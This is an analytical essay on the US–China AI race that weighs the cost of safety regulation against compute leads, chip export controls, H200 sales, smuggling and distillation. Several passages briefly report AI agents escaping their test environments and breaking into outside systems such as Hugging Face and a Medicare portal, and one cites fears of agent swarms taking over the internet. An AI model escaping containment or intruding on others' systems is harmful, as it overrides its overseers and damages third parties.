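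The best-known estimate of what safety rules would cost comes from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on losing the race with China. He considered laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and started with the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do this, and he estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Because big AI companies pay higher salaries, he assumed one would spend $25 million on similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the training cost.

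Alexander then asked people who worked at AI companies whether that seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, which gave him 1%. He guessed that the next set of rules, perhaps outside audits and checks on chip locations, might add another 1%.

If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction *c* and the budget stays the same, a compute lead of *R* falls to *R*/(1 + *c*). Alexander started with a tenfold lead in total compute, so rules that raise the cost by 2% leave America with 9.8 times as much effective compute as China.

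These inputs date from November 2025 at the latest, before SB 53 came into force and Trump allowed sales of the H200, and when the cost of training GPT-6 was a forecast. The step from 0.1% to 1% rests on a few conversations. So it makes sense to ask what happens if Alexander is badly wrong.

The cost can also be converted into time. Alexander thinks a tenfold compute lead is worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, then a cost of *c* shortens the lead by *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*), where *T* is one to two years. The results are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much time a given compute lead is really worth.

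| Added cost of training | What remains of a tenfold lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| 50% | 6.7 times | 2–4 months |

Starting from a compute lead of six to one or fourteen to one would change the middle column but not the last one, so the exact compute lead matters less here than whether the lead in time is really one to two years. If the lead in time is only three months, a 2% cost still loses less than a week, but a 10% cost could use up a third of the lead and a 50% cost could use up all of it.

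The United States has a tenfold compute lead over China but is only three to nine months ahead in AI. Copying and distillation probably explain some of the difference. Another reason is that no single American company has all of America's chips. Parrack puts one leading American laboratory at about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Using Alexander's conversion from compute to time, that is a lead of six to thirteen months, which is much closer to the observed gap.

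### Krishnan's reply

Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. His main objection is that no organisation can keep safety work separate from the rest of its work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and Krishnan thinks they slow the business down by far more than 2.5%. Every extra approval slows trial and error, and a laboratory's progress depends on doing that quickly. He also wonders whether the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance work. One reader replied that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted AI companies to take some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

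Rules can also expand over time, which Krishnan calls the regulatory ratchet. Financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after 2001 both began with sensible precautions and kept growing. State AI laws already cover discrimination in Colorado, training data in California and chatbots that must identify themselves in Utah, and a company has to comply with each differently.

Krishnan also doubts that China will stay a follower. Alexander says China accepts being a year or two behind on models because its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. Krishnan finds this explanation convenient. Alexander acknowledges that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he believes in it. China already leads in electric cars and solar panels, and its government can move money quickly once it sees an opportunity.

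This last objection is a good one, but wanting to lead doesn't mean being able to. Chan told Congress that limited access to chips and limited capital hold Chinese laboratories back. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing could fix the capital shortage by deciding to, but the chip shortage would take longer to fix unless America sells China chips.

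To show how much is uncertain, Krishnan took five questions, including how suddenly AI improves, how hard alignment is and how soon China catches up. He allowed four answers to each, which makes 1,024 combinations, and had Anthropic's Claude assign the probabilities. He doesn't claim that the results are accurate. But he thinks Alexander's conclusion holds in only some of these combinations, and that the useful question is which regulation someone is proposing and why.

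Krishnan is right that the 1% figure isn't a measurement. But he writes as though it came only from the $25 million for testing, when Alexander had already multiplied that by ten to allow for friction. To reduce a tenfold lead to 6.7, safety rules would have to cost about five hundred times as much as the testing itself. That is hard to believe of a disclosure law but easier to believe of everything legislators might add over the following decade, which is a reason to examine each addition carefully.

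Rules on the businesses that use AI are a separate problem, and Alexander worries about them as much as Krishnan does. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and companies that use AI for decisions to assess the AI for discrimination every year, notify the people it affects and let them appeal. Alexander fears that small organisations would give up on AI. America would then lose ground in deployment, where China is strongest, and a compute lead wouldn't necessarily make up for it.

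### Why a delay is different from a cost

A company can cover a higher cost from its budget, but a delay shortens the lead by the full length of the delay. If a law made every developer wait three months, America would lose three months of its lead whether it had ten times as much compute as China or only twice as much. That would be a quarter of a one-year lead, an eighth of a two-year lead, or almost all of the 93 days that Raschka found. On the assumptions behind the table, the delay would reduce the lead as much as adding 33–78% to the cost of training.

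How much of its lead America loses to a three-month test depends on whether development can continue during the test. If a company can train its next model while testers examine the finished one, customers get everything three months late, but research continues and the delay doesn't grow. If work on the next model can't start until the last one passes, every generation adds another three months, which comes to a year after four generations. A thirty-day test before release, like the one in the federal government's voluntary programme, delays research little as long as development continues during the test.

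The clearest delays of 2026 that Parrack describes came from safety failures. OpenAI had failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which delayed it by weeks to months. Over the summer its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, and the company has notified more than a hundred organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might not slow development if it avoided such setbacks. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company, and a slower OpenAI might have had some of the same accidents later.

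Pacing needs its own calculation because it changes the speed of research for as long as it lasts. Let *s* be the speed of American research as a multiple of China's. After *D* months of pacing, the lead changes by (*s* − 1) × *D* months. If America stops completely, *s* is zero and a six-month lead is gone in six months. If America slows to half China's speed, the same lead lasts a year. If it slows only to China's speed, it keeps its lead.

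Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because adding chips and AI researchers doesn't speed up research proportionally. On that estimate, a leading American laboratory could work at just over half its full speed and still keep up with a Chinese rival. If China put half its compute into research and America used the same amount, America would have about seventeen times as much compute as China left for everything else.

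The figure of 1.9 is probably too high. If American research went that fast, the lead should grow by most of a month every month. But Raschka's lags for Chinese open-weight models at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lead could be growing among private models, but it seems likelier that copying lets Chinese developers recover much of what they lose by having fewer chips. Parrack also considers what happens if China pools its compute and American companies can't, in which case no single American laboratory might have much of an advantage.

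Copying can also help preserve the lead. If Chinese developers depend on American models, slowing the American models slows the Chinese ones as well, so the lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay. *America First*, an essay on pacing, makes this argument using a rough estimate by the AI researcher Gavin Leech of what explains the progress of open models. The essay says it is unclear how confident Leech is in the numbers, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

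How companies use the compute that pacing frees also matters. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Once a company crossed one, it would have incentives to shift chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models and building applications. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for users. Either policy would slow America's progress at the frontier while giving it more AI to deploy.

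### Whether safety work could widen the lead

Alexander thinks it's too early to say even whether safety rules would slow America down or speed it up relative to China. He and others suggest several ways the rules might help America, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the laboratories aren't on course to keep out a determined government. Krishnan replies that theft doesn't seem to be driving Chinese progress, and that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars. They could both be right, since one successful theft could matter enormously even if none has mattered yet. But SB 53, as Alexander describes it, requires companies to report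 how they protect their weights, which doesn't by itself make them secure. Securing the weights also wouldn't prevent distillation, which needs only a model's outputs.

There is much better evidence that chip smuggling is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total compute. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Tags that reveal a chip's location could expose smugglers, and safety advocates want them because any agreement to slow down would need some way of checking where the chips are.

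Stopping chip smuggling could add far more to the American lead than testing rules would use up. Alexander cites an IFP forecast that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much compute as China if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. These figures show only the size of the problem, and location tags might not stop smugglers. Tags on new chips can't recover the ones already in China. They also might do little about the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, because those chips may be where their owners say they are.

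The idea that safety makes AI easier to adopt rests mostly on analogy. Krishnan grants that cars with seatbelts beat cars without them, and he thinks a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering, like making sure a model does what its user asks. That seems right, but companies already have commercial reasons to do that work. A law helps adoption only if it makes companies do more than their customers would have demanded, or if it gives customers a reason to believe their safety claims.

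Alexander's remaining argument, made in 2025, is that even a small AI disaster could cause a panic and much harsher rules, as the attacks of September 2001 did for aviation. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 support part of this. The failures delayed the company directly, and after a series of such incidents the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. A rule that delays a company by six days saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a one-month setback by more than 20 percentage points, or of a three-month setback by more than about 7. But SB 53, a disclosure law in force since January, didn't prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping. Stricter testing or containment rules might do better, but they would probably also cost more than 1%.

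## Compute estimates: what chip sales to China do to the lead

Safety rules that added 2% to the cost of training would shorten the American lead by three to six days, according to Scott Alexander's conversion of compute into time. Chip sales could shorten it by many months or by almost nothing, depending on how many are sold. The Carnegie Endowment (December 2025) wrote that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

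### From the first controls to the Shenzhen summit

The policy began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau issued another rule a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, that it could still sell in China.

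The Trump administration restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, then began licensing sales again in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no revenue from H20 sales to China that quarter. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the H20 or another of Nvidia's weakened chips.

That autumn the US government considered letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. Trump refused in November but approved sales of the H200 in December. The H200 is from Hopper, the generation before the B300's Blackwell, and is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

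The Bureau of Industry and Security published the terms in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026 as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now consider each application individually. The rule limits China to half the volume that American customers receive and requires that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity away from those customers.

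The US tightened the controls again on 16 November, as Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers need a licence to supply overseas data centers that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is American. The rule formally repealed a Biden-era regulation on worldwide chip sales that nobody had enforced.

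The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes a hard line on technology before meeting Xi, so the timing may have been tactical. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia the week before had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating over chip diversion to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a clash between Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room.

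Bessent seems to have won. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official name for AI since September.) Huang was back at Nvidia by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said his return would not bring back the old policy.

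### What reached China

For most of 2026, permission to sell the H200 to China made almost no difference. In late February an official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Two days later, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026) reported that Nvidia had licences for small amounts but no revenue yet. By May Washington had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but the sales were now stalled because Beijing hadn't approved the imports (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)).

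Some chips did reach China later in the year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Then Nvidia stopped shipping them. Its interim head, Colette Kress, didn't say why or for how long. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast.

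About 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia's reported sales are much too small to include most of them. China wants to depend less on American technology, and it held to that policy even though its companies were short of compute.

Smugglers probably delivered more chips to China than Nvidia did. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis looked for the smuggled chips in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports shipping to China.

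Many of these are ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the ones that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues value the diverted AI hardware at $11 billion or more in 2026, several times the licensed sales Nvidia reported. They believe even more chips reach China by re-export from the United States.

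### How the Institute for Progress made its forecast

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which Alexander used, is the best-known forecast of how sales would affect the compute lead. The institute opposes the sales. It wrote the paper when Washington was considering allowing B30A sales, so its export scenarios assume a better chip than the one Trump approved. All its ratios compare the chips each country would add in 2026 and leave out those already installed.

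The researchers began with American output. They estimated Nvidia's 2025 production from its revenue and prices, and assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips in use would grow 2.3 times in 2026. Nvidia uses 63% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so they divided Nvidia's output by 0.63 to estimate the total for all American chip designers, including Google and Amazon. The total for 2026 was equivalent to 6.89 million B300s.

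To add up the computing power of different chips, the researchers used total processing performance, a measure from the export rules. It multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A B300 performs 15,000 trillion a second on 4-bit numbers and scores 60,000, so it counts as 3.8 H200s.

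The estimate assumes that American customers would get three quarters of the output, or 5.17 million B300-equivalents. For China, it takes the average of two forecasts of Huawei's production, 62,000 and 160,000, and adds half again for other Chinese chipmakers, which gives 167,000. The American total is 31 times as large. Using only the lower Huawei forecast raises that ratio to 56, and using only the higher one lowers it to 22.

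The researchers started from an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, or about 4% of American output by computing power. The same share of 2026 output would be 276,000 B300-equivalents, which would raise China's total to 443,000 and cut the ratio to 11.7. If every smuggled chip meant one fewer for other customers, the ratio would be 11.2. Alexander rounded these figures to ten.

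In the main export scenario, China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output, or almost 2 million B300-equivalents. The ratio is then 2.4 if manufacturers can make extra chips to replace the exported ones and 1.7 if they can't. The 45% is an educated guess based on 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China.

Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, redid the calculation for the H200. They expected America to add 21 to 49 times as much compute as China if there were no chip sales or smuggling. The range is wide because a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200 when both use 8-bit numbers, but 7.6 times as fast when the B300 uses 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't use. Calculations with fewer bits are less accurate, and American companies were still working out how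 far they could rely on them.

Unlimited H200 sales would have reduced the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. Khan and colleagues also estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to match American training clusters for about 50% more money, a premium the Chinese government might help pay.

### What happened in 2026

The forecast of American output has held up well. The Institute for Progress assumed that the computing power Nvidia produced would rise by 88% over the year. It probably rose by more than that, because Nvidia's revenue from February to October 2026 was $293.6 billion, almost exactly twice that of the same months in 2025, and newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar.

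The forecast for China may have been too low. It implies that Huawei makes about one thirty-ninth as much computing power as Nvidia, while Somala and Bye's separate estimate for Epoch AI is one twenty-fifth. If the Epoch AI estimate is right for 2026, America added about 20 times as much compute as China, not counting any American chips that reached China.

A server with eight B300s cost about $530,000 in 2025, so the $11 billion of diverted hardware would amount to roughly 166,000 B300s, or fewer if smugglers charged a premium. A single H200 reportedly cost $40,000–55,000, so the licensed sales come to about 44,000–60,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 for each of several companies. Those H200s have the computing power of only 12,000–16,000 B300s.

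In total, America gained roughly 12 to 15 times as much compute as China in 2026. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the trade statistics miss some smuggling. Either way, 2026 looked much more like the institute's smuggling scenario than its export scenarios, and the licensed sales made little difference.

This could change quickly if Beijing let the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. They have as much computing power as 158,000 B300s, almost as much as the institute expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in a year, and would lower the ratio for 2026 to about nine or ten. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have presumably passed the American controls already.

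These ratios leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up 1 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's installed compute. If the November rule cut off all of them and America could use them instead, America's lead in installed compute would rise from about six to one to about ten to one. The rule won't achieve that much, because it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

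But the rule is having an effect. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

### What the ratios are worth in time

Under Alexander's conversion, a tenfold lead equals one to two years (*T*, as before), so an *R*-fold lead equals *T* × log₁₀(*R*). A twofold lead is about 3.6 to 7.2 months. The table applies this formula to the institute's scenarios, and the lower ratios assume that chips for China come out of other customers' supply.

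| Scenario for 2026 | Ratio of American to Chinese compute added in the year | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 18–36 months |
| No exports, smuggling continues | 11.2–11.7 | 13–26 months |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output (B30A) | 3.3–4.0 | 6–14 months |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output (B30A) | 1.7–2.4 | 3–9 months |

If America's compute advantage over China fell from tenfold to twofold, its lead would shrink by 8 to 17 months. That is about eighty times the reduction caused by safety rules that add 2% to the cost of training.

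The number of months depends almost entirely on Alexander's assumption about how long a lead a tenfold compute advantage gives, and he may have set it too high. America's models are only three to nine months ahead of China's, and it has about six to fourteen times as much installed compute. To fit those figures, a tenfold advantage would have to give a lead of about three to twelve months, and falling from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by two to eight months. Large chip sales would still shorten it by about eighty times as much as safety rules would, because the same conversion from compute to months applies to both.

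The table also measures the lead by one year's additions alone, though China would still have to catch up with the chips America already owns. This matters less than it might seem, because the institute expected American companies to make more computing power in 2026 than existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Suppose that America began the year with 14 million H100-equivalents and China with 2.8 million. America's installed lead would be about 7.5 to one after a year of continued smuggling, or about three to one after a year in which China bought 45% of Nvidia's planned output. On Alexander's conversion, one year of large sales would shorten America's lead by five to nine months.

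### The case for selling

Nvidia has an interest in selling to China. Brookings doesn't sell chips, although it accepts donations from technology companies. Its authors consider looser controls defensible if superintelligence isn't imminent. A country that expects AI to improve gradually over decades has time to rebuild a lead, and it may reasonably care more about market share and about which country's technology everyone uses.

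This is the best argument for the sales, but anyone selling the H200 to China in 2026 should be fairly sure that nothing decisive will happen before about 2028. The chip came out in 2024, and companies have used each recent generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years, according to Khan and colleagues. It is harder to be that sure now than it was in December 2025, after a year in which AI began doing much more of the work of building its successors.

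Another argument for chip sales is the revenue. When Trump approved the H200, he said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. So far they have brought in little. The government's quarter of $2.4 billion in sales is $600 million, and losing the sales would hardly have affected Nvidia. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Nvidia was selling every chip it could make anyway. The revenue would become important if China bought 45% of Nvidia's planned output, which would provide 22–28% of the American industry's AI chip revenue. But in that scenario, America would add only about twice as much compute as China.

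Supporters also hope that selling chips will keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese companies do now train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, but China's leaders are trying to end that dependence and have discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has always used access to foreign technology to develop its own. "Always" is probably too strong, but the government has left 600,000 chips in a warehouse while its companies need them, which shows that it will give up a lot for independence.

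Opponents of the sales also underestimated how long Beijing would refuse the chips. In October 2025 the institute predicted that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would be short-lived or limited, and the LessWrong post called it highly unlikely that China would turn down the better B30A. Smuggling and renting may have made it easier for China to refuse the licensed chips. If so, the November rule could make China more willing to buy them.

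A subtler version of the argument is that if America gets too far ahead, China will panic and put a higher priority on making its own chips, and that modest sales would prevent this. Alexander replies that anyone who wants a small lead now for this reason can't also oppose safety rules because they might shrink it. That seems right. Other people think a chip shortage makes Chinese researchers more efficient. Alexander answers that strict regulation should then make American researchers more efficient too. He also thinks the claim about Chinese researchers is false, because Chinese models don't use compute more efficiently than American ones.

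### The case against selling

Anthropic has published some of the strongest arguments against selling chips to China. It competes with Chinese developers for customers and with Chinese buyers for scarce chips, so it would benefit from a ban. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has no such commercial interest, but he is defending export controls he helped to make in the Biden administration.

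They worry most that China would gain compute it can't get any other way. Huawei sells everything it can make and still can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. McGuire also expects large sales to help Chinese companies build cheap data centers in other countries and compete with American ones there.

McGuire's most original point is that if Washington regularly allowed sales of chips that are eighteen months old, the policy would become more generous every year, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than China's. Under such a policy, Nvidia could have started selling Blackwell chips to China in the middle of 2026, even though no Chinese company planned to match the best of them this decade. The licensed chips that Nvidia reported in November were all Hoppers, so Washington has not yet made such sales a regular policy.

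The H200 needs the same kind of memory as Blackwell chips and similar manufacturing capacity. When these are scarce, making H200s for China leaves fewer Blackwells for everyone else. It also reduces the world's total compute, because a silicon wafer yields more computing power as Blackwells than as Hopper chips like the H200. The January rule was supposed to prevent this, but compliance is hard to check because nobody can observe what a factory would have made otherwise. Scarcity also has a smaller effect than the sales themselves. In the institute's main export scenario, the sales lower the ratio from more than 11 to 2.4, and scarcity lowers it further to 1.7.

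Anthropic worries most about losing the lead when models are becoming dangerous and developers need time to test them, which is when a lead is most valuable. A country that has lost its lead by selling chips can't get them back. This is the reverse of the Brookings argument, but the two sides would probably agree on much of the policy if they agreed on when superintelligence will arrive.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes selling chips to China but limiting both their performance and their number. The January rule caps sales of each product to China at a share of that product's American sales. A chip that sold well in America can therefore go to China in large numbers, and each newly approved product adds another allowance. An annual limit on the total computing power China can buy would protect the compute lead more directly, if Washington could also control smuggling.

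## Other sources of competitive strength, and whether chip sales make safety work pointless

Export rules control how many American chips China can buy, but not how many chips it makes, how much it learns by copying American models, or what its factories and armed forces do with AI. Some of these could matter as much as the chip sales.

### Chips that China makes or rents

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares two American policies. Under the loose one, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud companies. Under the strict one, Washington cracks down on chip smuggling and compute rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives the expected 2030 ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese companies can use.

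| American policy | If Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | If it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 17 | 5 |

By these estimates, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking would shrink America's lead as much as a loose export policy would. If that growth happens, the policy matters less, because loosening it lowers the ratio from 5 to 3 instead of from 17 to 5.

America has the advantage in chipmaking for now, since Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. But Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* described in 2025. SEMI, an industry association, expected China to spend about $38 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, compared with about $70 billion for America, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

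Huawei's Ascend chips seem to have become useful for running models before they were good enough for training the best ones. DeepSeek reportedly spent much of 2025 trying to train a model on Huawei chips without success. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

Sales of American chips probably wouldn't slow Huawei much, because Beijing has been turning away licensed chips to make China more self-reliant. The sales would mainly help China in the years before Huawei can meet demand.

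Renting chips also favours China, and it was the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The US government has started to restrict it. A week after the November rule on remote access, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes bills in Congress, including a Remote Access Security Act, that aim to close the remaining gaps. A Chinese company that can buy chips has less need to rent them. For the US government, renting is safer than selling, because a provider can cut off access to rented chips, whereas nobody can recall chips that are already in China.

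### Electricity, researchers and efficiency

China has an advantage in electricity, and it is short of chips rather than data center capacity. But cheap power can't make up for scarce chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $530,000. If it draws 15 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, four years of power cost about $42,000, so even free electricity would save less than a tenth of the server's price. Chip sales don't change China's power supply, but they would let it use more of it.

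It's harder to say which country has the advantage in researchers. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* says China has amazing AI talent but concludes that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". That conclusion becomes more plausible as AI systems do more of the research, because a laboratory can then use chips to make up for a shortage of researchers. Chip sales therefore affect how much research a country can do, which used to depend mostly on the people it could train and recruit.

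China's laboratories have worked hard on algorithmic efficiency, which means getting more out of each chip. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, they had little choice because they lacked chips and capital. American companies have far more capital. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba's $53 billion is for three years.

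This effort hasn't given China an obvious lead in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten points out that most advances in either country soon reach the other, through publication or theft. Chip sales would reduce the pressure on Chinese researchers to use compute efficiently, but they would also let them run more experiments, which is how people find better methods.

### Copying

Distillation favours China because it is behind. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese models over "IP theft", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the panic backwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*).

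Distillation mostly requires access to someone else's model, so a complete ban on chip sales wouldn't stop it. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation as well as tighten the chip controls, and thinks democracies could then have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Stealing a model's weights also helps whoever is behind, but here chip sales matter. A thief needs chips to run the stolen model, so the more chips China has, the more it gains from a theft.

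Publishing weights is a less clear advantage. China has the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill around the world, but they also let American companies run the same models on a much larger stock of chips. Export policy affects this only indirectly, by making it easier or harder for Chinese companies to train their next open model.

### Factories and armed forces

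China is probably strongest at applying AI in the physical world, as the survey Zhou reported also suggests. Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts somewhat worse models and tries to win by building them into robots, drones and missile targeting systems.

The military balance is much less certain. Bauschard points out that a country with a better model still has to find minerals, build factories, train engineers and get drones to the fighting. China is good at much of that. Parrack answers that America could run enough AI systems to set several defenders against every attacker. That helps in cyberwarfare, but less in a war that uses up drones by the thousand.

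Chip sales matter here to the extent that the work happens in data centers. A factory that plans production with a large model needs chips like the H200, but a drone generally carries a much smaller chip, which China can make in large numbers.

### Manheim's argument

The policy researcher David Manheim argued in 2025 that policy on chip production matters less than people suppose. If AI becomes far more capable within a few years, he reasoned, new chip factories will come too late. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and took about five years to start producing chips there. If AI improves gradually, adding perhaps 1–5% to annual economic growth by 2030, he expected the countries that use it most to gain the most, wherever the chips come from.

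Manheim treats chips as capital, which flows wherever it earns the highest return. A ban then works like a tax, and smuggling continues as long as it is profitable. If China made every chip in the world but OpenAI would pay twice as much as Chinese companies for computing time, many of the chips would end up serving OpenAI.

Someone who works on chip export policy replied that most of the interesting possibilities lie between the two cases. If the decisive years fall between 2025 and 2035, a compute lead of two or three years could matter a great deal. Chips are also easier to control than most goods, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

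These replies partly persuaded Manheim. He still doubted that policy on where chips are made would matter much, but accepted that export controls probably would. He also agreed that a chip's origin matters for security, because a buyer can't really check it for back doors afterwards.

A chip factory takes years to build, while an exported chip can be in use within months, so a fast takeoff weakens the case for subsidising factories but strengthens the case for controlling exports. Dario Amodei's account of how AI sped up in the summer of 2026 makes a fast takeoff seem more likely than it did when Manheim wrote. Manheim thinks that if takeoff is fast, global cooperation to prevent a loss of control will probably matter most, and fights over hardware could do more harm than good.

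In the gradual case, Manheim is probably right that adoption matters more than chips. If so, America should worry about rules that discourage schools and small businesses from using AI, rather than about tests on frontier models.

### Whether a smaller lead makes safety work pointless

Few people have argued in print that chip sales make safety work pointless. The claim seems to come up mainly in comment threads and conversation, where people disagree about the effects of the sales. alesziegler, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum after the H200 decision, couldn't make sense of the arguments that easing chip controls was bad for humanity. Other commenters have suggested that selling chips might make the world safer, because American developers would have fewer chips or because China would have less reason to attack Taiwan.

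People who publish on the subject tend to start from the same worry and conclude, as Anthropic does, that the US government should restrict chip sales. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines "holding the line on export controls" and coordination with China on safety.

America risks more by delaying when its lead is smaller, but a smaller lead doesn't make American AI systems any safer. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, escaped. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. The number of H200 chips China had bought had no bearing on those break-ins. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The same applies to misuse, since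 whether criminals can use an American model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installed.

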